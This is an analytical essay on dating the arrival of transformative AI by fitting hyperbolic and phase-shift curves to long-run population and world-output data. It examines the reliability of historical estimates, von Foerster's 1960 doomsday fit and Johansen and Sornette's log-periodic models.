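# Dating the Transition to Transformative AI from Long-Run Trends: The Case for a Phase Shift Within Twenty Years

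## What it means to date a transition from a trend

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most attempts to forecast its arrival rely on evidence about computers, such as how fast they improve, how they compare with brains, and what AI researchers expect of them. In a smaller body of work, researchers look at the whole of human history instead. They collect estimates of population or of gross world product (GWP, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year) going back thousands of years, observe that growth has sped up, and work out when the old pattern must give way to a new one. They call this change a phase shift, a phase transition or a change of regime, meaning a lasting move from one pattern or rate of growth to another.

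The claim is that these long-run trends point to a phase shift between now (October 2026) and about 2046, and that AI will cause it.

### How large a change, and by when

The definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined the term as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept underestimating how large a change this meant, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. People who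 talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller.

Comparing the transition to the industrial revolution gives a rough scale but no test of whether it has happened. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for, say, AI systems that outperform humans in many jobs to bring about a "comparable" change. Forecasters who work with growth data set a numerical threshold instead. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses annual GWP growth above 30%. *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, treats average growth above 10% a year, sustained for long enough, as roughly equivalent to a phase transition. The world economy would double in under three years at 30% growth and in a little over seven at 10%, compared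 with about twenty at present.

Growth isn't climbing towards either number today, so the forecast has to be indirect. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares the problem to heating water on a stove. At 150° Fahrenheit there are no bubbles to extrapolate from, but someone who tracks the temperature and knows that water boils at 212° can still make a forecast. Similarly, no index of "transformativeness" rises year by year, so the forecaster has to find an underlying quantity that does move regularly and argue about what happens when it reaches a certain level.

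"Within twenty years" also needs a calendar year, because forecasters have counted from different starting points. Counted from today, it means by 2046. Muehlhauser's note gives at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, twenty years from 2016. Karnofsky gives more than 10% by the same year, but he was looking fifteen years ahead. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message, thought the economy might move to a faster mode of growth "within the next 50 years or so", or by about 2048. Two years later, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) wrote of the next century.

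Critics have long complained that people always predict AI twenty years ahead. Muehlhauser reviewed the published forecasts in 2016 and thought a weaker version of the complaint had some merit because, judging by eye from a chart, the median forecast date had moved later by about one year per calendar year. An advantage of fitting a curve is that the predicted date stays fixed until somebody refits the curve, so it can be proved wrong.

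### Three shapes of growth

The date depends heavily on the shape that the forecaster takes history to have.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. If y is the size of the economy and s is a constant, then

dy/dt = s·y

and at 3% a year y doubles about every 23 years, for as long as the equation holds. Extending the curve produces large numbers but never a date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the blow-up date (many authors call it the singularity). Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that exponential growth needs no interaction between members of a population, because if two separate populations each grow at rate s, their union also grows at rate s. But people copy one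 another's inventions. A bigger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. This idea feedback loop makes the growth rate depend on the economy's size.

In a sequence of exponential phases, growth is steady for a very long time and then shifts, fairly quickly, to a much faster steady rate. The simplest way to write it is as a sum:

y = a₁·e^(r₁t) + a₂·e^(r₂t) + a₃·e^(r₃t)

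Each term grows at its own constant rate r. The fastest-growing term starts out too small to notice but eventually becomes much larger than the others. The Metaculus essay labels the phases foraging, farming and industry, and puts their doubling times at very roughly 100,000, 1,000 and 10 years.

Forecasters fit both the hyperbola and the sequence of growth phases to much the same data. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the plain-language companion to Roodman's paper, plots GWP since 10,000 BCE on axes that turn a hyperbolic curve into a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as ripples along it. For someone who believes in growth phases, those ripples are the main events. The choice of shape also determines what would count as a break. A jump to 10% growth would be a break if history is a sequence of phases, but if history is hyperbolic, it would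 continue the old trend after a pause, and the break would come when growth stopped following the curve. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every GWP figure up to 2046 and still disagree about whether the old pattern had ended.

The phase view doesn't necessarily imply less extreme growth, either. As Roodman remarks in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, if every new phase is far faster than the last and soon gives way to another, the sequence as a whole also goes to infinity.

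### From a growth rate to a date

A single equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The acceleration exponent, B, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. At B = 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. At B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE is B = 0.55, which means that doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

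Some authors reserve "hyperbolic" for B = 1. Roodman objects in a comment that this can mislead, because growth can accelerate even if B isn't 1. The question for dating is whether B is above zero, since any positive value yields a blow-up date.

To find that date, start from today's size y₀ and solve the equation:

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks by the same amount every year. When it hits zero, y is infinite, because the bracket carries a negative power. That happens at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), which is the same thing as 1/(B·s·y₀^B). And s·y₀^B is just today's growth rate. So:

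**years to the blow-up date = 1 / (B × current growth rate)**

At 3% growth and B = 1, this gives 1/0.03, or about 33 years. At B = 0.55, it gives about 61 years. At B = 0, the denominator is zero, so there is no finite date. The doubling times show how a quantity can pass every finite level in 33 years.

| B | First three doublings from 3% growth (years) | Years to the blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
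| 0 | 23.1, 23.1, 23.1 | never |
| 0.55 | 19.2, 13.1, 9.0 | about 61 |
| 1 | 16.7, 8.3, 4.2 | about 33 |

With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings (16.7 + 8.3 + 4.2 + ...) take only 33.3 years in total. Over the first doubling, the rows for exponential growth and for a path to infinity differ by a few years, and they would be hard to tell apart with noisy data.

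The rule can also be used backwards, to find the growth rate that a given date requires, and the result is a problem for the twenty-year claim. A blow-up date in 2046 requires B times the growth rate to equal 0.05. The world economy would have to be growing at 5% a year now if B = 1, and at about 9% if B = 0.55. At 3% growth, B would have to be about 1.7. A forecaster who starts from current growth and uses either of the usual exponents therefore gets a date well after 2046 (2059 for B = 1, 2087 for B = 0.55). The earlier dates in the literature come from curves fitted to the whole of history, which can imply growth well above the recent rate. For example, under the simple rule, Roodman's median of 2047 and his B correspond to growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but actual growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to trust the long record or the last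 few decades.

### The blow-up date, the end of the trend, and the arrival of AI

The word "singularity" has caused a lot of confusion in this subject because writers switch between its meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine in the literature, including infinite progress, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, and the emergence of superintelligence. Anyone forecasting from long-run trends has to distinguish three dates: when the curve goes to infinity, when the old trend ends, and when transformative AI arrives.

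The blow-up date is a property of the fitted equation, and no serious forecaster expects output to become infinite. The economist Robert Solow mocked models in which output passes "any stated bound before Christmas". In the LessWrong discussion of *Phase Transitions and AGI*, one defender of the hyperbolic model claims only that growth follows the curve until it runs into physical constraints, which may be a long way off, perhaps beyond growth of 1,000% a year. Whether there is a blow-up date at all depends on the choice of formula. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve their successors, gives the example dy/dt = y·log(y), which is superexponential because its percentage growth rate rises forever, but which never reaches infinity in finite time. The same study shows that if each trip around a feedback loop takes at least some fixed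 minimum time, no rate of improvement per trip can produce a blow-up. When a fitted equation does have a blow-up date, that date is a deadline before which the equation must stop being right, even if it is right up to now.

The old trend can end long before that deadline, and in any direction. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to population that reached infinity in November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, 58 years before the curve's end date, and has since fallen by half, Roodman notes. The slowdown came from the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanies rising incomes, and had nothing to do with AI. Growth could also end in collapse. When Roodman adds exhaustible natural resources to a simulated economy, output takes off and then crashes as the resources run down.

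Nor would a break necessarily give much notice. Going by the two past transitions, the Metaculus essay reckons that signs appear less than half a doubling time ahead, which at today's pace means less than ten years. On that estimate the absence of any sign in 2026 is very weak evidence against a break in the early 2040s. (Two cases are not many, and people in 1750 weren't collecting GWP statistics.)

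Transformative AI is a candidate cause of the break, but the date it arrives is separate from the date of the break. The Metaculus essay gives AI about a 65% chance of being the cause if a phase transition happens in the next hundred years or so. The estimate is no higher because the cause might be a technology that nobody can yet see. In 1400, for example, industry wasn't growing especially fast relative to anything else.

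The meaning of a forecast date depends on how transformative AI is defined. The essay defines it as whatever development in AI triggers a phase transition, so transformative AI causes the break in the trend by definition. Karnofsky defines it by capability and asks when AI systems will be able to automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. Such systems could exist for years before growth figures changed. Muehlhauser also allows for a lag, saying that the full impact need not have arrived by the forecast date but might be more or less locked in by then. A curve with a blow-up date near 2046 therefore can't establish the twenty-year claim by itself, because it leaves open whether growth would break upwards and whether AI would cause the break.

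The forecaster first picks a quantity, checks how good the historical estimates are, fits a curve, and reads off a date, or a range of dates if the model includes randomness. Someone who prefers growth phases or lists of historical milestones works from the gaps between past breaks instead. The forecaster then argues that AI would restart an acceleration that stalled in the 1960s, and compares the forecast with trends in AI itself. Before putting a probability on a break by 2046, the forecaster has to ask how such forecasts go wrong near the date they predict.

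## Choosing the quantity to extrapolate and checking its data

Nobody has measured technology directly over thousands of years, so forecasters extrapolate a stand-in for it, usually world population or GWP. The choice can move the forecast by more than a century. When Roodman fits the same model to both series from 10,000 BCE, he gets a median blow-up date of 2047 for GWP and 2175 for population.

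### Population or output

Population is a reasonable measure of technological change while people live near subsistence, because better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep then feed more people instead of making each person richer. On the usual estimates, population grew about 106-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, while income per person grew only about 1.4-fold. Population is no longer a good measure. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) gives several series, and in the one closest to standard statistics, population grows sevenfold between 1800 and 2000 while income per person grows more than eightfold. Since the 1960s, population growth has slowed much more than output growth.

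Roodman prefers GWP because he thinks output better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. GWP also suits his model, in which society reinvests part of what it produces. If the same equation were applied to population, people would be the only input to making more people. The model fits income per person poorly, though that might seem the purest measure of technology. Income per person barely moved for millennia and then shot up, and when the model is fitted to it, the median simulated path reaches infinity by 6600 BCE.

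GWP can also miss major advances. Anton Howes, an economic historian, points out in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that an invention affects total output only in proportion to the size of its sector. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed GWP, because most of the economy was farming. The same is true today of advances in farming and manufacturing, which are both small parts of the economy.

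Standard GWP figures also value past output at recent prices and don't account for new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on things that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth since then by four, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. This raises GWP growth between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to about 234-fold. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also improved before 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

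A forecast depends on whether population or the size of the economy drove the acceleration, which AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open. If population drove it, falling birth rates should slow growth, unless machines can do the work that extra people used to do. The slowdown in population matters less if the size of the economy was the cause.

### How the ancient figures are made

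*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) describes three ways to estimate ancient populations. Geneticists can date mutations in today's gene pool and infer when populations grew or shrank. But their methods track "effective" population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can shrink while the headcount grows, for instance when one tribe wipes out and replaces another. Archaeologists can count bones, tools and pots, but deposits decay and the record is too patchy for world totals. The remaining option is to add up regional estimates and adjust them in light of historical arguments, which Newberry calls "educated guess-work".

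Much of the guesswork goes back to one book, the 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They relied heavily on older estimates, especially some from 1948, and for the period before 10,000 BCE they reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorilla populations. The economist Michael Kremer used their figures in his 1993 paper on population growth and technology, a classic statement of the idea feedback loop. Angus Maddison, who spent his career estimating historical incomes, used them to fill gaps in his own data. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, is nearly identical to the atlas for dates before the mid-20th century.

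Agreement between sources is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, according to Roodman, but De Long warned that this doesn't mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". HYDE's own error ranges are much wider, at ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

Income is even harder to estimate. Maddison's world figures start in 1 CE. Before that, Roodman assumes $400 per person per year in 1990 prices, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and multiplies by 4 million people to get a GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. Between Maddison's dates up to 1500, he assumes that income rose and fell with population, so his series shows world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, a period that includes the Black Death. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the plague because fewer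 people shared the same land.

De Long estimated ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. For 1 to 1000 CE, this gives a rise in income per person from $404 to $494, whereas Maddison later estimated a fall from $467 to $453. In *Must-read*, DeLong (2016) passes on a more basic complaint from the economic historian Emanuele Felice, that Maddison-style figures assume differences in the cost of living between countries stayed the same for centuries or even millennia.

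Either way, early GWP mostly reflects population. On the figures above, population accounts for about 93% of the growth in GWP between 10,000 BCE and 1500, measured in logarithms. In De Long's series, even the rest comes from population growth. Accelerating curves in population and GWP therefore shouldn't be counted as two separate pieces of evidence about the period before 1800.

### Garfinkel's case for ignorance

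In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel asked whether growth sped up steadily between the start of farming and the 20th century, and found almost no evidence that it did. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

Whether population growth accelerates in Kremer's data can depend on a single figure. He has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these numbers, population doubled about every 1,850 years before 1 CE and about every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth clearly accelerated. But if the true number in 1 CE was 255 million, which is 50% higher and well within HYDE's range, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed.

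Garfinkel also took the population data from 10,000 BCE to 1700 at face value and ran a regression to estimate the acceleration exponent B. He got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Exponential growth (B = 0) and an exponent of 0.4, which would produce a blow-up date, are both well within that range, so the test gives little reason to prefer either.

Including the industrial revolution makes the exponent clearly positive, but Garfinkel argues that a single jump in the growth rate could also make it positive. If growth had been zero before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, a regression on that history would still yield a positive exponent. A good fit to the full record is therefore compatible with a few separate jumps.

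He prefers jumps, mainly because of what economic historians write about the period. China had about 30 times Britain's population in the 18th century, so if more people means more ideas, it is odd that the industrial revolution happened in Britain. Institutions can also hold back growth for decades, as a comparison of North and South Korea shows, and growth can surge once the obstacle is gone. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much people could make or move.

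Better data might settle the matter. Garfinkel looked at studies that estimate population region by region by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal. Most of their graphs show a short, large spike in population, which the archaeologists often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling stretch. This looks more like jumps than a smooth curve, but Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for telling the two apart.

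### The replies, and what survives

The longest reply came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He accepted that the figures for 1 CE to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but thought that throwing them out mostly returns everyone to their starting assumptions. Those figures had also supplied some of the evidence against smooth acceleration. He thought the starting assumptions should favour continuous growth with random ups and downs, because a model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better by default. He said this model fits the data after 1500 terribly, because growth kept accelerating for centuries instead of switching to a new steady rate.

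Garfinkel answered that a worldwide transition would be messy in any case, and that those centuries had an unusual boost from potatoes and maize, which arrived from the Americas and could grow on land too poor for wheat or rice. The data aren't good either. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

Christiano regards a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China as noise. A model like Roodman's, run forward from the Middle Ages, can easily miss the date of industrialisation by 500 years. This seems a fair defence of the model, but it also seems to weaken the case for using the model to pick out a particular twenty-year window.

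Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, though he found the radiocarbon evidence the best part of the critique and was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. His main complaint was that without a stated theory of the errors, any shape can fit any data, because any mismatch can be counted as error. Kremer had at least checked whether his errors behaved like random noise, and Garfinkel's hypothetical world with a single jump doesn't address that check.

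In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the accelerating curve a reasonable though ambiguous fit, and argues that if Garfinkel is right, his own broader case would be weaker but would still stand. Hanson's growth phases also suggest a dramatic change this century. Economic models in which automation leads to explosive growth don't depend on ancient data. And a history of separate jumps is still a reason not to treat constant growth as normal. Garfinkel agrees with much of this. He says that growth has jumped twice, and that a natural estimate of the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%.

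But "at least once more" could mean at any time. If the record is a few jumps, the curve that pointed to 2047 no longer holds, and we lose the most direct reason to expect the next jump within twenty years rather than two hundred.

### Where to start the series

The starting year determines which of these problems a forecast inherits.

| Data | Blow-up date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 | Roodman |
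| GWP from 1 million BCE, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2041 | Roodman |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 2047 | Roodman |
| GWP, about 0 to 500 CE only | between 1700 and 2000 | AI Impacts |
| GWP, 500 to 1000 CE only | around 2100 | AI Impacts |
| GWP, 1300 to 1950 only | late 20th century | AI Impacts |

Starting the series one million years ago adds three population figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson called them "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer ones, but one of the newer figures seems to contain an error. Its author gave a population of half a million, while the land area and density he used imply nearly 10 million. Any series that starts this early is also suspect because, before language developed perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, inventions may have spread no faster than the inventors' descendants. Roodman's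 model gives a 98% chance that the economy never takes off when it is fitted from one million BCE, but makes takeoff almost certain when it is fitted from 10,000 BCE.

Yet dropping those million years only moves the forecast date from 2041 to 2047. Switching between yearly and ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves it by 19 years, nearly the full length of the paper's twenty-year window.

A series that starts in 10,000 BCE includes the beginning of farming, so it has two possible jumps instead of one. A series that starts at year 0 or later includes only the industrial acceleration, and the AI Impacts dates show how unstable extrapolation becomes when it uses only a few centuries. Starting in 1500 gives the best data and an unmistakable acceleration, but is too late to show whether that acceleration continued an older trend.

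How much the period before 1500 should count depends on whether the record is measured in years or in doublings of output. If growth is equally likely to speed up in any year, years are the right unit, and the period makes up about 96% of the record since 10,000 BCE. If growth tends to speed up once every few doublings, as Christiano assumes, the period counts for less than half, because GWP doubled about seven times before 1500 and has doubled about eight times since.

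### Checking a series

A reader can start by checking who first estimated a figure, since this is often not the person cited for it. Newberry tried this with a United Nations table that goes back to 1 CE. The table cites earlier UN publications, but none of those he found had figures from before 1950. When several sources trace back to the same atlas, they count as one source.

The next step is to find out what the estimate was made from. The demographer John Durand graded Colin Clark's earlier figures from A to D, with D for numbers based only on an assumed growth rate. Most got a D, and outside China no figure from before 1750 got better than a C. A D-grade number is useless for testing a growth model because it was produced by assuming one. For GWP, it helps to recalculate population times income per person with income held at subsistence and see how much of the curve remains.

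The next check is to change or drop the oldest points and fit the curve again. Roodman scaled his ancient GWP figures down and then up, by a factor of about 2.7 at the earliest date and progressively less towards the present, and the median only moved to 2050 and 2043 respectively. This suggests that errors all running in one direction matter little, but it doesn't test the effect of a mistake in a single figure, like the one for 1 CE. Garfinkel's regression was more sensitive to the oldest data. When he gave longer intervals more weight, growth appeared to accelerate well before the industrial revolution, but this result came mostly from the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that data point, the evidence for acceleration before roughly the industrial revolution disappeared.

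## Fitting one accelerating curve and reading off a date

The most direct way to date a transition is to assume that one hyperbolic curve describes the whole record, fit it, and find the date when it reaches infinity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, did this for world population and got 13 November 2026, which is next month.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

In 1960, researchers usually modeled population growth as slowing with crowding. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this might hold only for creatures that can't communicate well and therefore have to compete. Creatures that can communicate can form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature, and each new member can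 make that player more capable.

They offered little evidence for this beyond the growth of cities and mass communication, and claimed only that the idea was "not absurd". It is an informal version of the idea feedback loop, and it leads to the same equation for accelerating growth, which they solved for the population N in year t:

N = K/(T − t)^k

Here K is a constant, k is 1 divided by the acceleration exponent B, and T is the blow-up date, which they called "doomsday".

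To fit it, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out any that they suspected of copying one another. The best fit was:

- T = 2026.87, ± 5.5 years
- k = 0.990, ± 0.009 (so B is about 1.01)
- K = 179 billion, ± 14 billion

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday gives roughly the population. The .87 puts doomsday in mid-November. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

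Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* explained that he was using the equation to draw attention to his warning about accelerating growth, and that he wanted birth control encouraged by measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Critics still called the prediction exotic and the formula suspiciously simple, and complained that no model supported it, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025). Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1962 follow-up article in which von Foerster and his two co-authors contrasted "projections" with "forecasts". A projection describes what would follow if a pattern continued, while a forecast also claims that it will continue.

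The original paper didn't always distinguish between extrapolating in years and in doublings. It claimed that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years, because the extrapolation went only 4% beyond a record nearly 2,000 years long. The 4% figure is correct in years, but the curve still had infinitely many doublings to go after 1958, so in doublings the extrapolation was far longer than the record.

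They also estimated that Charlemagne, given their equation and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. However, they measured these errors against their own 1960 estimate, so the comparison shows at best that the estimates were converging, possibly on the wrong date.

### Doing the fit by hand

Anyone can do a simple version of this fit with two dates and some arithmetic. Setting k to exactly 1 gives N = C/(T − t), where C is a constant. Turning both sides upside down gives

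1/N = (T − t)/C

so 1/N falls in a straight line and hits zero at T. Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N against the year, as physicists do when they study phase transitions, because the date can then be read straight off the axis. (He gets 2030 from the data for 1700 to 2000.) Von Foerster and colleagues instead plotted population against the time left until doomsday, with both on logarithmic scales. That plot is good for finding k, but it can't be drawn until someone has chosen T.

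Two points fix a straight line. Suppose that population reaches n billion in year t₁ and n + 1 billion in year t₂. Since N × (T − t) always equals C,

n·(T − t₁) = (n + 1)·(T − t₂)

and solving for T gives

**T = t₂ + n·(t₂ − t₁)**

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts world population at one billion in 1804, two billion in 1927 and three billion in 1960. The first two dates give T = 1927 + 1 × 123 = 2050, and the last two give T = 1960 + 2 × 33 = 2026.

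The second answer matches von Foerster's year exactly, but this is mostly luck. On a perfect hyperbola every pair of dates would give the same T, and these two pairs disagree by 24 years. Moving the middle date one year later makes the first answer two years later and the second two years earlier. Nobody counted the world's population in 1927. If it had actually reached two billion in 1921, both pairs would give 2038, so an error of six years in one date could account for the whole disagreement.

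The same method gives a date T from any two population figures, N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂: T = (N₂t₂ − N₁t₁)/(N₂ − N₁). It can also be applied to earlier periods, since Johansen and Sornette give rough figures of 300 million people 2,000 years ago and 600 million in about 1600.

| Years compared | Population (billions) | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1600 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 3200 |
| 1600 and 1804 | 0.6 and 1 | 2110 |
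| 1804 and 1927 | 1 and 2 | 2050 |
| 1927 and 1960 | 2 and 3 | 2026 |

On these numbers, Elizabeth I's forecast would have been off by more than a thousand years. The predicted dates also get steadily earlier, so growth sped up more than a single hyperbola with k = 1 allows. One rough estimate for the year 0 shouldn't count for much, but this pattern is a reason to doubt any claim that one curve covers the whole period.

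### What a close fit is worth

A close hyperbolic fit is good evidence that growth wasn't exponential. If population had kept doubling every 1,600 years, it would have been about 0.7 billion in 1960 instead of 3 billion, and no plausible error in the data could explain the difference.

It is much weaker evidence about the date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) uses the same kind of hyperbola, with a blow-up date of about 2040 and a constant of 240 billion, and finds that it fits population data before 2000 well. The table compares its values with those from the 1960 formula, in billions of people.

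| Year | Population | Curve ending in 2026.87 | Curve ending in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.12 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.79 | 3.00 |

Both curves fit reasonably well. The one ending in 2040 is slightly closer on most of these figures, though its date is 13 years later than the other's, a gap more than twice the error that von Foerster and colleagues stated. The curves separate clearly only near the end. For 2020, the curve with the earlier end date gives about 27 billion people and the other gives 12 billion (actual population followed neither). Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues point out that whenever the data stop well short of the blow-up date, the fitted numbers must have large errors, even if the curve appears to match the data accurately. Physicists have the same problem with liquids near a critical point.

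The stated error was only 5.5 years because it measures how far the date can move if the formula is exactly right and the estimates scatter randomly around it. It leaves out the chance that the formula is wrong, or that many of the estimates are wrong in the same direction. Errors from these sources can be much larger. The 1960 paper gave the exponent k to within 0.009, but once more population data became available, researchers reported values from 0.7 to 1.

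The 7% figure has a similar weakness. The 1960 formula implies a world population of about 95 million in the year 0. Later estimates for 1 CE are roughly two to three times as high, at 170 million (Kremer) and 300 million (Johansen and Sornette). The 7% therefore measures agreement only with the 24 estimates accepted for the 1960 fit.

The formula can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. When von Foerster and colleagues ran it backwards to find "Adam", the date at which the population was one, they got 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They noted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. The fit also doesn't show how long the assumption will hold in future.

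A predicted date that seems to come true may be weak evidence for the curve. One estimate put a singularity in the growth of GDP per person in 2005, close to the 2008 financial crisis, but *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) regards the match as essentially a coincidence.

### Letting the data choose the date

Forty years after the original paper, Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with more data. They used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, De Long's estimates of world GDP, and six share indices, including the Dow Jones from 1790 and the S&P from 1871. Their main estimate was that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years. Only the first few years of that range, 2042 to 2062, fall within twenty years of today.

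Johansen and Sornette found that having a computer search for the combination of date and exponent with the smallest error didn't work well, because many different combinations had almost the same error. The years left on a hyperbolic curve equal k divided by the current growth rate, so growth of 2% a year could mean k = 1 with 50 years to go, or k = 2 with 100 years to go. To tell the two apart, a forecaster has to look at past growth, and the data get worse further back. A century earlier, the first curve would have been growing at 0.67% a year and the second at 1%.

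They therefore fixed the date in advance and checked whether the data fell on a straight line when they plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left until that date. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. A power law (N proportional to a power of the time left) makes a straight line on such a plot, and the slope gives k. The fits for all three dates captured the recent acceleration. Later dates fit the recent figures better and the earliest figures somewhat worse.

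For GDP and the share indices, they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060, and again found all three acceptable. The fitted exponent changed with the date. For the S&P, k was 1.10 for 2040, 1.25 for 2050 and 1.40 for 2060. This procedure gives a definite exponent for each date but can't be used to choose between the dates.

When Johansen and Sornette did leave the date free, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P. The population fit had k = 1.9, nearly double the value from 1960. They themselves considered these dates unreliable.

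No critical date was estimated from world GDP. It appears only in the straight-line tests, so the claim that population and output share a critical date depends, on the economic side, on share prices. The economic curves also differ in kind from the population curve, because the power law was fitted to the logarithms of GDP and share prices, to reduce the effect of inflation, but to population itself. If the logarithm of GDP follows a hyperbola, GDP itself eventually rises faster than any hyperbola.

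Johansen and Sornette's model gives a theoretical reason to expect a shared date. In it, technology and capital each help the other grow. Together they can reach infinity even when neither would alone, and both do so at the same time. But the dates from the simple fits agreed only roughly.

### Adding waves to the curve

Johansen and Sornette argued that the ups and downs around the curve weren't all noise. To narrow the range, they added log-periodic oscillations, which are waves that get shorter by a constant factor as the blow-up date approaches. In their best fit to population, each wave is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. For example, peaks might come 200, 74, 27 and 10 years before the blow-up date.

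Waves like these contain information about the date. In the example, the first two gaps between peaks are 126 and 47 years. If every later gap shrinks by the same factor, the remaining gaps add up to 47/(2.7 − 1), which puts the end about 27 years after the third peak. A forecaster who can see three real peaks can therefore work out T without knowing k.

The full formula is

N = a + (T − t)^(−k)·[b + c·cos(ω·ln(T − t) + φ)]

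Without the cosine, the formula is a power law with four adjustable numbers (a, b, k and T). The cosine adds three more, for the size of the waves (c), their spacing (ω) and their starting point (φ). Adding the waves moved the best-fitting date for population from 2078 to 2056 and reduced the typical error from 0.111 to 0.030.

Seven adjustable numbers is a lot for a series of 18 or 19 points. Johansen and Sornette argued that only T, k and ω are free, because a, b and c follow from the others by solving linear equations, and φ just sets the unit of time. This isn't convincing, because a, b and c are still chosen to suit the data. The slope and intercept of a straight line also come from solving linear equations, and adjusting them lets the line fit any two points perfectly.

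On the other hand, the error did fall by nearly three-quarters. Adding three extra fitted numbers would be very unlikely to reduce it that much by chance if the errors in the population figures were independent of one another, but they aren't, because, as Johansen and Sornette note, the figures for past centuries come from some kind of statistical regression. Smoothed figures tend to drift above and below any slightly wrong curve in long, slow swings, which a cosine can fit well. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the simple power law has the wrong shape, but much weaker evidence that history contains waves converging on a date.

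They also subtracted the main trend and found a regular rhythm in what was left, at about the expected spacing. This check isn't independent, though, because they removed the trend using the fitted curve and its date.

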